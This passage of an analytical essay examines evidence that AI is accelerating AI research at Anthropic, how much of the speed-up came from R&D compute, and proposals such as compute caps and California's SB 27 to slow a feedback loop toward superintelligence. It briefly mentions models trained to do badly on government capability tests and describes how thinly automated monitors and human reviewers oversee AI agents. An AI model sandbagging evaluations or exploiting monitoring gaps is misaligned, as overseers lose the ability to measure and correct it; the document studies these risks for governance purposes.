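| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 8.7 | 280 | 37 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 2.9 | 245 | 66 |
| Kimi K3 | 3,125 | 2,930 | 3.6 | 165 | 75 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 6.1 | 130 | 23 |

All four slowed sharply after the first day, but Fable 5 still closed 82% of the gap. A one-day experiment would have missed more than half of its gain.

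The agents improved the training of a small model, but their own research ability stayed fixed while the problem got harder. Jones's equation predicts slowing growth in that case whenever β is above zero, so this slowdown is not evidence that self-improvement dies away. TasteVal also keeps the model doing the research fixed. To test the feedback loop, an experimenter would have to use the discoveries to train the next agent, then check whether that agent improved faster with the same chips.

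### METR's assessment of Anthropic

AI companies do use AI to develop the next model, so their loop is more complete, but their resources aren't fixed. The most detailed outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use.

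The main public measure is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast scores rose before and after October 2025.

| Estimate | Pace relative to the earlier period |
|---|---:|
| Anthropic's models | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways to analyse the data | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |

On the first estimate, Anthropic made almost two years of progress, at its earlier pace, in one year. METR also judges overall that the pace of progress has roughly doubled, but Bot Mutiny adds that METR would not be surprised by a multiple near 1.3 or 3. The judgement covers well-specified tasks, which have clear answers, but news reports tended to omit this condition. For example, AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

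The estimate depends on which models are included. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that adding recent internal models raised it from about 1.7 to 1.9. With public models alone, one could still argue that progress had jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. The estimate falls to 1.4 when all developers are included, and METR offers two possible reasons. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, making the later rise look steeper than it was, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

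METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change, and that it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

Readers can't check most of this because Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", as METR puts it, to avoid helping other developers. The public can examine the benchmark trend, but not the reasons for attributing 80% of the acceleration to AI. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

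Anthropic's own estimate was close to METR's. In the public version of an August 2026 document, the company said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thinks those models may already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

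METR's finding surprised some people who follow the question closely. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. The surprise makes the result more informative, but it covers only one company over about a year and was measured mainly on tasks with clear answers.

### From doubled progress to tenfold faster researchers

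If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Ajeya Cotra (2026) works out how much more in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version.

The first step is to separate algorithms from training compute. Suppose that two thirds of past progress came from better algorithms and one third from larger training runs, and that training compute has kept growing at its old rate. For overall progress to become twice as fast, algorithmic progress must become 2.5 times as fast, since ⅓ + ⅔ × 2.5 = 2. If the split was half and half, it must become three times as fast. These growth rates compound, so if algorithms used to become 3 times as efficient each year, progress 2.5 times as fast would make them about 16 times as efficient each year (3^2.5).

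Next, Cotra accounts for experiment compute. If it matters as much as labour and grows no faster than before, the speed-up in labour has to be the square of the speed-up in algorithmic progress. Because the first step is uncertain, Cotra puts the required speed-up in labour at 4 to 9 times.

The last step accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Months of faster progress have used up improvements that researchers would otherwise have found later, so AI has to help more and more just to keep the new pace. Cotra guesses that this raises the required speed-up to about ten times, close to the 12 times that Anthropic staff informally report. A tenfold speed-up is like giving each researcher ten days for every calendar day, which would help much more than hiring ten times as many people.

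The result of the second step depends heavily on the weights. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt's 2026 essay for Redwood Research, gives labour a weight of 0.55 and experiment compute 0.45, but calls 0.7 and 0.3, or the reverse, somewhat plausible. The table shows how much faster researchers must work to make algorithmic progress 2.5 times as fast, before allowing for new ideas becoming harder to find.

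| Weight on labour | Required speed-up of researchers |
|---:|---:|
| 0.7 | 3.7 |
| 0.55 | 5.3 |
| 0.5 | 6.3 |
| 0.3 | 21 |

Other estimates of how much faster researchers must work to double the overall pace differ just as much. METR (2026) guessed in July that about 3.5 times as fast would be enough. Greenblatt understood a forecasting model by the AI Futures Project to require about 8 times. Anthropic had suggested that it would take roughly ten times the speed-up it observed. Its staff had reported a fourfold gain, which would imply about 40 times, and Greenblatt thought that far too high.

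The reported 12 times is also weak support for Cotra's estimate, because it may not measure the same thing. In the survey by METR (2026), people reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times in the value of their work, but said that AI made them a median of 3 times as fast. AI can speed up tasks that weren't worth doing, or that people would have skipped without it. When Anthropic staff reported a fourfold gain, Greenblatt guessed that it was about 1.55 times, lower by a factor of 2.6. Dividing 12 by the same factor gives 4.7, a little below the 5.3 in the table. Nobody knows whether this correction still applies, but the staff reports could be much too high and still fit a doubled pace.

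If researchers work 12 times as fast, the speedup is three times the figure Cunningham and colleagues used when they found the feedback loop too weak to sustain itself. Cotra argues that the acceleration could compound, and that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. For a laboratory with fixed resources, though, the calculation depends on the second step's assumption that experiment compute grew no faster than before.

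### How much of the acceleration came from more compute

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes that assumption. If AI makes researchers more productive, they have more ideas to test, and each chip used for testing becomes more valuable. Anthropic therefore had a strong reason to increase its R&D compute as AI improved. Karthik Tadepalli uses Greenblatt's weights:

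software progress = labour^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

Suppose AI makes the labour input 2.5 times as large. With fixed compute, progress becomes 2.5^0.55, or 1.66, times as fast. An extra chip also becomes 1.66 times as valuable to the research. With these weights, a company that can still get chips at the old price should therefore add them until its R&D compute has also grown 2.5-fold. Progress is then 2.5 times as fast. With fixed compute, reaching that speed would require a 5.3-fold increase in labour.

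When two factors multiply, a natural way to divide the credit is in proportion to their logarithms, which here gives labour 55% and compute 45%. Tadepalli applies this split to the 80% of the acceleration that METR attributes to AI. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), a summary written by an AI model, gives the result as 44% of the acceleration for AI, 36% for extra R&D compute and 20% unexplained.

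METR and Tadepalli could both be right. If Anthropic added chips because AI had made them more useful, then AI caused the whole 80%, including the part that came through the chips. But a laboratory that couldn't get more chips would not have gained that part. In the example, its algorithmic progress would be 1.66 times as fast instead of 2.5. If algorithms account for two thirds of progress and training compute keeps growing at its old rate, overall progress would be about 1.4 times as fast instead of 2. By coincidence, 1.4 is also METR's estimate for all developers.

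Tadepalli's split is a prediction about what a well-run company would do, and no public figures confirm that Anthropic did it. Tadepalli accepts that chips may become more expensive as a company adds more. The company has to buy them or take them from training and customers, and the last chips may cost it far more than the first. According to Barlark, AI would get 80% of the credit it shares with compute only if the cost of an extra chip rose about 2.5-fold with every doubling of R&D compute. If labour and compute are poor substitutes, higher costs matter less, and AI's share stays below 75% even if the cost rises fourfold with each doubling.

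Anthropic may also have been slow to reallocate its chips. But for AI to earn 80%, the company would need to have made less than a third of the best adjustment after a year, and Tadepalli would be "shocked" if a leading laboratory managed its compute so badly. METR's figure would also hold if labour had a much higher weight. Tadepalli rejects a weight of 0.9 because AI companies spend less on staff than on R&D compute, but this argument, like Ho and Whitfill's estimate, assumes competitive markets.

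The interviews with Anthropic staff give some direct support. Barlark quotes one researcher as "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute, no longer bottlenecked on code". Another described being able to try ten ideas and see which work. Both remarks suggest that AI has increased the demand for experiments. Anthropic could also afford more compute. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* puts Anthropic's revenue growth at about tenfold a year, compared with three- to fourfold at OpenAI.

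Tadepalli accepts that experiment compute may not hold Anthropic back over the next year, but thinks this is because Anthropic can get more of it. If so, we can learn very little from METR's finding about bottlenecks about a laboratory with a fixed number of chips.

OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used for internal AI coding rose 100-fold in six months, a figure that is even harder to interpret. The share must have started at 1% or less, since it can't exceed 100%. It could have risen from 0.01% to 1%, leaving almost all the research compute for other uses, or from 0.5% to 50%, taking up half of it. Either way, OpenAI increased its AI labour by giving it more chips, so the rise doesn't measure better algorithms or how much faster its research became.

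### Data that would separate the explanations

The benchmark trend alone can't distinguish faster researchers from more R&D compute. With Greenblatt's weights, the values in each row of the table make algorithmic progress 2.5 times as fast. The table lists R&D compute relative to the level it would have reached if its earlier growth had continued, because the old rate of progress already depended on that growth.

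| Explanation | Effective labour | R&D compute | Pace if R&D compute had stayed on trend |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Faster researchers only | 5.3 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Both, in equal proportion | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1.66 |
| More compute only | 1 | 7.7 | 1 |

The most useful missing figure is therefore Anthropic's monthly R&D compute since March 2024, when METR's comparison begins, divided between experiments, training and AI agents. Training compute alone isn't enough, because a company can run many more experiments without using more chips to train its main models. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposes to publish something close to this breakdown, along with measures of how much of the research AI does and how well people oversee AI agents. The document includes a snapshot of the current figures, but that can't show whether compute grew faster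 after October 2025 than before.

Anthropic could also measure algorithmic efficiency directly by training models of several sizes with its algorithms from October 2024, October 2025 and October 2026, and comparing how much compute each year's algorithms need to reach the same capability. If the efficiency gain was much larger in the second year than in the first, better algorithms would explain at least part of the acceleration. As with the estimates of past gains, the company would have to account for inventions that save more compute at larger scale and for any data it had bought.

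Neither measurement would show how much the AI tools contributed. To find out, the company could randomly assign research teams to four combinations of old or new AI tools and an old or new compute allowance. If Greenblatt's weights are right and both inputs have grown 2.5-fold, teams with new tools and the old compute would progress 1.66 times as fast as teams with neither. Teams with old tools and the new compute would progress 1.51 times as fast, and teams with both 2.5 times as fast. The teams with new tools and the old compute are the closest match to a laboratory with a fixed supply of chips. If their lead over the teams with neither kept growing from one generation of tools to the next, that would be direct evidence that the feedback loop gets stronger without more compute.

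## Judging which inputs can be controlled, and how well

In *How Smart Are Humans?*, Skalse expects that without strong recursive self-improvement, growth would be "bottle-necked by resources which you could control", such as memory, data and processor time. An experimenter can decide how many chips a research team gets. Outside an experiment, Skalse's argument assumes that somebody can stop a developer from getting more.

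Sebastian Benthall had made a similar argument in *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), a reply to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warnings about superintelligence. Benthall models an intelligent agent as one that predicts its surroundings by updating its beliefs on new data. Such an agent can rewrite its code to make better use of its data and hardware, but this doesn't give it new data or faster processors. Benthall concludes that self-modification alone can't produce a sudden leap in ability, and that people worried about superintelligence should focus on regulating data and the hardware that stores and processes it.

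Showing that self-modification has limits doesn't show that those limits are close. Benthall and Skalse also both assume that people can control data and hardware.

### Rating the inputs

Outsiders can control growth through an input if they can measure how much of it a developer has, if they can withhold it, and if the developer can't easily replace it. The ratings in the table are rough.

| Input | Can outsiders measure it? | Can they withhold it? | Can a developer replace it? |
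|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Yes, in large data centres | New ones, mostly | Partly, with better algorithms |
| Memory chips | Yes, at the factory | New ones, mostly | Partly, with methods that need less memory |
| Electricity | Yes | Yes, but only for a whole site | Yes, with its own generators |
| Data | Partly | Bought data, but not public text | Partly, with tasks that a program can check |
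| Algorithms | Hardly | Hardly | Often, by finding them again |

Chips are the easiest input to control, for four reasons given by Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. Large-scale AI development takes thousands of specialised chips and a lot of power, so outsiders can detect it. Chips are physical objects, so a seller can refuse a buyer. Their speed is easy to measure, and a few companies dominate several steps of their manufacture. Anthropic likewise says that "compute is among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process" (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*).

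But even the strictest ban on exporting new chips would leave the example laboratory with the 100,000 it already has, and it could use them for whatever research it liked.

Memory chips are also scarce and made by very few companies. According to *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (Android Authority, 2026), the market researcher IDC estimates that supply agreements and locked-in AI orders take about half of available memory capacity. IDC expects the average smartphone price to rise about 29% in 2026. The shortage isn't holding AI back, because AI companies are outbidding the makers of cheap phones. Controlling AI through the memory supply would require someone to refuse buyers who can pay.

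Electricity is easy to measure. If each of the laboratory's chips draws 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, the cluster uses 140 megawatts, which is more than 100,000 American homes use. But a meter measures only total power, not how much goes to experiments and how much to answering customers' questions, and a utility that cut the power would stop both. Some AI companies also generate power with their own gas turbines.

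Some kinds of data are easier to control than others. Nobody can take back the public text that developers have already downloaded. A regulator could more easily watch the market for expert-built tasks, but better algorithms make some of those tasks unnecessary.

Algorithms are hard to control on every count. A description of one may fit in a few pages, and a researcher who changes jobs still remembers it. Other researchers can also find the same algorithm on their own, even if it is kept secret. So Skalse is right that the external resources are easier to control than the algorithms. How much control over self-improvement those resources give depends on how far better algorithms can replace them.

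### Chip controls on China

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. These restrictions are the largest real test of control over hardware. They had a gap because data centres in other countries let Chinese laboratories use Nvidia chips without importing them, as The Business Times reported in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). For example, a laboratory in Beijing could use chips in Malaysia.

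A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to close this gap. It requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Unnamed sources told The Business Times that Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all remote access to these chips.

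Suppose the doubling means that research runs at half its old pace. Greenblatt's formula gives labour a weight of 0.55 and compute a weight of 0.45, so the pace halves if both inputs halve, or if compute alone falls to about a fifth. Moonshot's forecast would therefore fit losing between half and four fifths of its research compute. A company that opposes a rule has reason to exaggerate its effects, but also to play them down to reassure investors.

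So far, the controls have not left China far behind. Sebastian Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that, on 3 December, the best model with downloadable weights, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. In October, Epoch AI had put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. These figures don't include the stronger models that American companies haven't released.

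Copying partly explains why the lag is short, so a short lag does not prove that a developer with few chips can keep up by inventing better algorithms. Chinese developers can train on the answers of American models (distillation), which replaces some of the compute they would otherwise need. In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including Moonshot, of doing this on an "industrial scale" (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, 2026). Sources disagree about how much distillation matters. In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), Reuters quotes an unnamed US official who says Washington considers it the main reason for the narrowing gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers call it one factor among several.

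American companies could try to withhold their models' answers, but they sell those answers to hundreds of millions of people and can't easily tell which buyers are collecting training data. Distillation helps a developer approach the best existing model, but a developer that catches up has no better model to copy.

Testing Skalse's claim properly requires knowing how fast a developer with few chips progresses when it has nobody to copy. The closest thing available is a guess in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which puts the American lead in raw capability at four to eight months and estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American development stopped. On those numbers, Chinese developers working alone would be substantially slower, but they would still progress at between a third and two thirds of the American pace.

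### Capping research compute

A cap on R&D compute would slow the example laboratory because it restricts what a developer can do with the chips it already has, whereas a limit on sales restricts only how many more it can get.

Anthropic has a lot of compute that could be reallocated. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, most of it on R&D and less than a third on serving customers. Tadepalli argues that if growing R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration, rules that restrict R&D compute become more attractive.

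The most detailed proposal is Dean and Larsen's *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026). Each company would log every job on its chips, including the hours used, the type of chip, who started the job and, for research, the code and data. It would then sort the jobs into those that make AI more capable and those that don't. Work that improves both safety and capability would count as capability work, since otherwise a company could relabel most of its research. Every two weeks or so, the company would publish the totals, along with descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen non-capability projects, and an independent auditor would check them.

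Dean and Larsen illustrate the proposal with two invented allocations.

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---:|---:|
| Making AI more capable | 64% | 19% |
| Other R&D, such as safety | 4% | 11% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

They also count customer traffic that feeds back into training, which brings the capability totals to 66% before the cut and 20% after it. The cut therefore leaves 30% of the original capability compute (20 ÷ 66).

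How much the cap slows progress depends on who does the research. If people do all of it, the cap reduces only the experiments, and Greenblatt's formula gives 0.30^0.45, or 58% of the old pace. If AI does all of it, the cap also reduces the number of AI researchers, and progress falls to 30% of the old pace.

| Who does the research | Labour left | Pace of algorithmic progress |
|---|---:|---:|
| People | 100% | 58% |
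| Half people, half AI | 65% | 46% |
| AI | 30% | 30% |

A cap therefore has more effect as AI takes over the work. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D work in August, up from less than 1% in February.

The cut would also do more if experiments and labour are poor substitutes for each other. Under the constant-elasticity formula with equal weights and ρ at −1, losing 70% of the experiments, with labour unchanged, would reduce the pace to 47% of what it was. So a sceptic who thinks a shortage of experiments would prevent a takeoff should also expect a compute cap to work well.

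At the example laboratory, a 20% cap would leave 20,000 chips for research instead of 60,000. The main training run alone uses 20,000 chips for 100 days. If the laboratory cut the chips for each use by two thirds, it would finish 50 convincing tests instead of 150 in 100 days, and its training run would take 300 days.

In a blog version of the proposal, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They think a year is probably too short to prevent an AI takeover, and would use the time to arrange something more durable.

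The AI Futures Project has also described a much stricter version. Companies would spend at least 70% of their compute on outside customers and 25% on safety research, which leaves 5% for making AI more capable. They would have to publish the safety research, so competitors would also get anything in it that was useful for capability. The group assumes that this research would still help capability as much as another 5% of compute. Capability research would then have the equivalent of 10% of compute, down from 66%, and progress would slow to about 15% of its old pace if AI did all the research.

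### What Anthropic has disclosed

Anthropic has begun to publish the kind of figures these proposals need. IT之家 reports that in the week of 13 to 20 July 2026, safety research used about 6% of Anthropic's AI R&D compute and made up about 12% of the R&D done by AI. Anthropic calls these estimates conservative because they leave out work that serves both safety and capability, as well as the compute for safety classifiers, which screen for misuse.

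Such figures are easy to misread. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) took the 12% to be the share of all R&D compute used by AI-driven research, which the actual figure does not measure. The article also reports that Anthropic discussed limiting the share of compute available to AI research agents as one possible use of such measurements.

A company that reports on a single week could also easily choose one that favors it. For example, it could run its largest experiments before the reporting period and spend the week serving customers. This is one reason to log every job continuously. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access to the underlying systems and data.

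### California's SB 27

In December 2026 the California state senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, which would make a cap compulsory from 1 April 2027. In *Analyzing SB 27*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) explain that the bill would apply to developers that spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI R&D in the past year and have trained a model with more than 10²⁵ operations. They support the bill and have advised one of its sponsors.

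The bill combines the cap with a delay. For some time after last changing a frontier model, a developer could train it, test it, sell access to it and use it for safety and security, but could not use it to automate research. The bill doesn't yet specify the percentage for the cap or the length of the delay.

A delay slows the feedback loop directly. In Ord's comparison of the loop to a loudspeaker and a microphone, a delay moves the microphone further away. Ten rounds of improvement that take 100 days each would finish in under three years. If every new model had to wait nine months before it could do research, the same ten rounds would take about ten years. This overstates the effect, because older models would keep working during the wait, but it shows why a delay matters most when the loop is fast.

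Unlike a deployment lag, a cap on AI R&D compute slows research from the first day, whether or not AI does much of it. For that reason, *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) rates a cap on its own as about equal to a lag or slightly better, and favors using both if politics allows.

SB 27's cap and delay cover only models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, which is a serious loophole because a company could do its research with a model below that threshold. Lifland and colleagues think a new model just under the threshold can probably already beat the older, larger models that a delay of several months would allow. They recommend removing or revising the exemption.

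### How better algorithms erode a cap

The loophole will also widen every year. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, a training run of 10²⁵ operations three years from now would match one of 2.7 × 10²⁶ today. That is more than the 1.5 × 10²⁶ that a leading model might use now.

A cap on R&D compute also slows the research that makes the cap less effective. The table shows what happens to a fixed compute allowance after the cut from 66% to 20%. The middle column shows how much work the allowance can do after three years, relative to its first day.

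| Pace of algorithmic progress | After three years | Until 20% does what 66% did |
|---|---:|---:|
| Old pace (3 times a year) | 27 times | 13 months |
| 58% of it | 6.9 times | 22 months |
| 30% of it | 2.7 times | 43 months |

The first row would apply if other developers weren't capped and their discoveries spread. In the last row, the cap takes more than three times as long to wear off. These figures assume that, apart from any slowdown, progress under a cap would match the historical trend, which came partly from growing training runs. At 1.5 times a year, the higher of the two fixed-scale rates calculated earlier, a fixed allowance would do only about 3.4 times as much after three years, even with no slowdown.

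A cap set as a percentage has a bigger problem, because total compute keeps growing. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You puts the company's spending at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If its compute grows fourfold a year, as its spending does, a 20% cap would let R&D use 80% of this year's total compute next year, more than the 66% it used before the cap. The company would be back to its old amount of R&D compute in about ten months.

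The same arithmetic gives 13 months for a 15% cap, close to Larsen and Dean's estimate of a year. The company would still have far less R&D compute than without the cap. But a percentage cap only delays the growth of R&D compute, while a limit on the number of chips would stop it.

Efficiency gains also spread to developers that no cap covers. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown distinguish two effects. More developers can afford to train a model of any given ability, and developers that could already afford this can train a better one. A rule that covers only the largest developers might therefore catch a dangerous ability when it first appears, but it can't stop smaller developers from reaching it later.

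For this reason, some proposed treaties also restrict research on algorithms. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor every cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips. Sixteen of these chips running at full speed for a year perform about 5 × 10²³ operations, half the limit. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, then after three years the same unmonitored cluster could do in a year what takes 1.4 × 10²⁵ operations today, 14 times the limit. The agreement would therefore also prohibit research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify.

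This means trying to control the input that ranked worst in the table. A ban could still work better than the table suggests, because researchers need compute to find out which ideas are good. A limit on large experiments would keep researchers from seeing the value of inventions like the Transformer, whose full benefits show only at scale. It would do much less to hold back methods that a researcher can work out on paper or test on a few chips.

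The limits could instead be tightened as algorithms improve. The AI Futures Project proposes that the government measure the most capable models, including those a company hasn't released, and change the compute shares if capability rises too fast. The government then wouldn't have to police ideas. But companies might train their models to do badly on the government's tests, and each tightening would start a new political fight.

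### Enforcement

In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Anton Leicht (2026) complains of proposals to pace AI development that "no one knows what that means." Leicht expects governments to try pacing anyway, and fears they will adopt a badly designed version if nobody has worked out a better one.

Dean and Larsen accept that their basic scheme of logs and audits would fail against a company determined to cheat. The company could use chips outside the system, or classify capability research as something else. They think extra measures could limit the error to about 6% even against such a company.

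The effect of a 6% error depends on the cap. If the error is six percentage points of a company's total compute, a company that reports using 20% could be using 26%, which is 30% more than it reports. In the case where AI does all the research, progress would then run at 39% of the old pace instead of 30%. Tighter caps need more accurate audits, because under a 15% cap the same error would let the company use 40% more than it reports.

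SB 27 is weaker on this point. Lifland and colleagues note that it doesn't require independent checks of the published allocations until October 2028, 18 months after the cap begins. Until then the regulator has no power to audit. Developers can also choose how they count operations. A startup that the law doesn't cover could use a frontier company's newest model to do research that then reaches that company.

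A lot of compute is outside the companies that a cap would cover. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most AI compute probably had less than half of the world's total between them. A capped developer that wanted to cheat could therefore rent compute from many places.

The usual reply is that every alternative needs the same audits. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) argues that a developer can evade almost any limit on research by doing the forbidden work on unmonitored compute. For example, a ban on using new models for research does little if the auditor is unaware of a tenth of the chips. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors working inside the companies, backed by penalties and whistleblower protection, would be enough for domestic rules. An agreement between governments would need more, because a government can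 hide a data centre or tamper with equipment. *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026) describes a small group of engineers working on technology for this.

### Rivals and cost

A country that slows down alone may lose its lead. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) starts from the game theory and argues that a one-sided slowdown doesn't work.

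The AI Futures Project replies that China would slow down too, because it would have weaker American models to distil and fewer American algorithms to copy or steal. If China got close anyway, the United States could speed up again. By the group's figures, a cap would also preserve the lead for longer than a complete stop. A country that is eight months behind and moves at two thirds of the old American pace would catch up with a halted rival in a year, but would take about 22 months if the rival kept moving at 30% of its old pace.

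That calculation could easily be wrong, because it assumes Chinese developers would gain nothing from the models that American companies kept releasing, and it starts from the longer end of the estimated lead. If the true lead is closer to the three months that Raschka found for public models, much less time is available. It would be safer to expect a one-sided cap to provide about a year of extra time, which is also the most that Lifland and colleagues hope for from SB 27.

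The direct cost to companies may be smaller than it looks, because chips taken away from research can serve customers. In Dean and Larsen's example, the share of compute serving customers rises from 19% to 51%. A company with more demand than it can meet would earn money from the change at first. It would lose later, when an uncapped competitor had a better model to sell, so companies have good reason to want a cap that covers everyone. The public would also wait longer for any benefits of better models.

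Ending the cap also carries a risk, because it could release several years' worth of growth very quickly. Chips will have kept accumulating, and researchers who had to manage with little compute may have found methods that work even better with a lot of it. The AI Futures Project calls this unused compute "dry tinder" and worries about it mainly in the case of international agreements, which might last for many years before they collapse.

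### Overseeing many AIs at once

People who control an AI's resources don't necessarily control what it does with them. A commenter made this point to Skalse, saying that a group of near-human AIs would be as hard to oversee as one superior mind. If the group is collectively far more capable than any group of people, people have to judge work they couldn't have done, just as they would with a single superior mind.

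Skalse suggests that dealing with a group has several advantages besides being able to keep the copies apart. An AI of ordinary intelligence is probably easier to align, meaning to give the goals its makers intend, and people could do this before letting the copies interact. People could also stay involved for longer and set the conditions under which the copies start to work together. Those conditions could affect how the group develops, as a country's early institutions shape its later history.

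These advantages are real, but a laboratory that seeks them risks falling behind its competitors. The example laboratory's 10,000 AI researchers make progress partly by building on each other's results. If the laboratory kept them apart, they would repeat each other's work, which would lower λ in Jones's equation and slow the research.

Anthropic's figures suggest that people can check only a little of such a group's work. According to IT之家, the company's AI agents made more than a billion decisions in August 2026, and an automatic system blocked about 0.002% of them. Other automatic monitors flag about 100,000 records a week as suspicious, and around 50 of those, or one in 2,000, reach a human reviewer.

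A cap would help somewhat. If it cut the number of agents to a third and the flagged records fell in proportion, the same reviewers could read about one in 670. The laboratory could also move some of the freed compute to monitoring. The reviewers would still have to rely on other AIs to choose which records to read.
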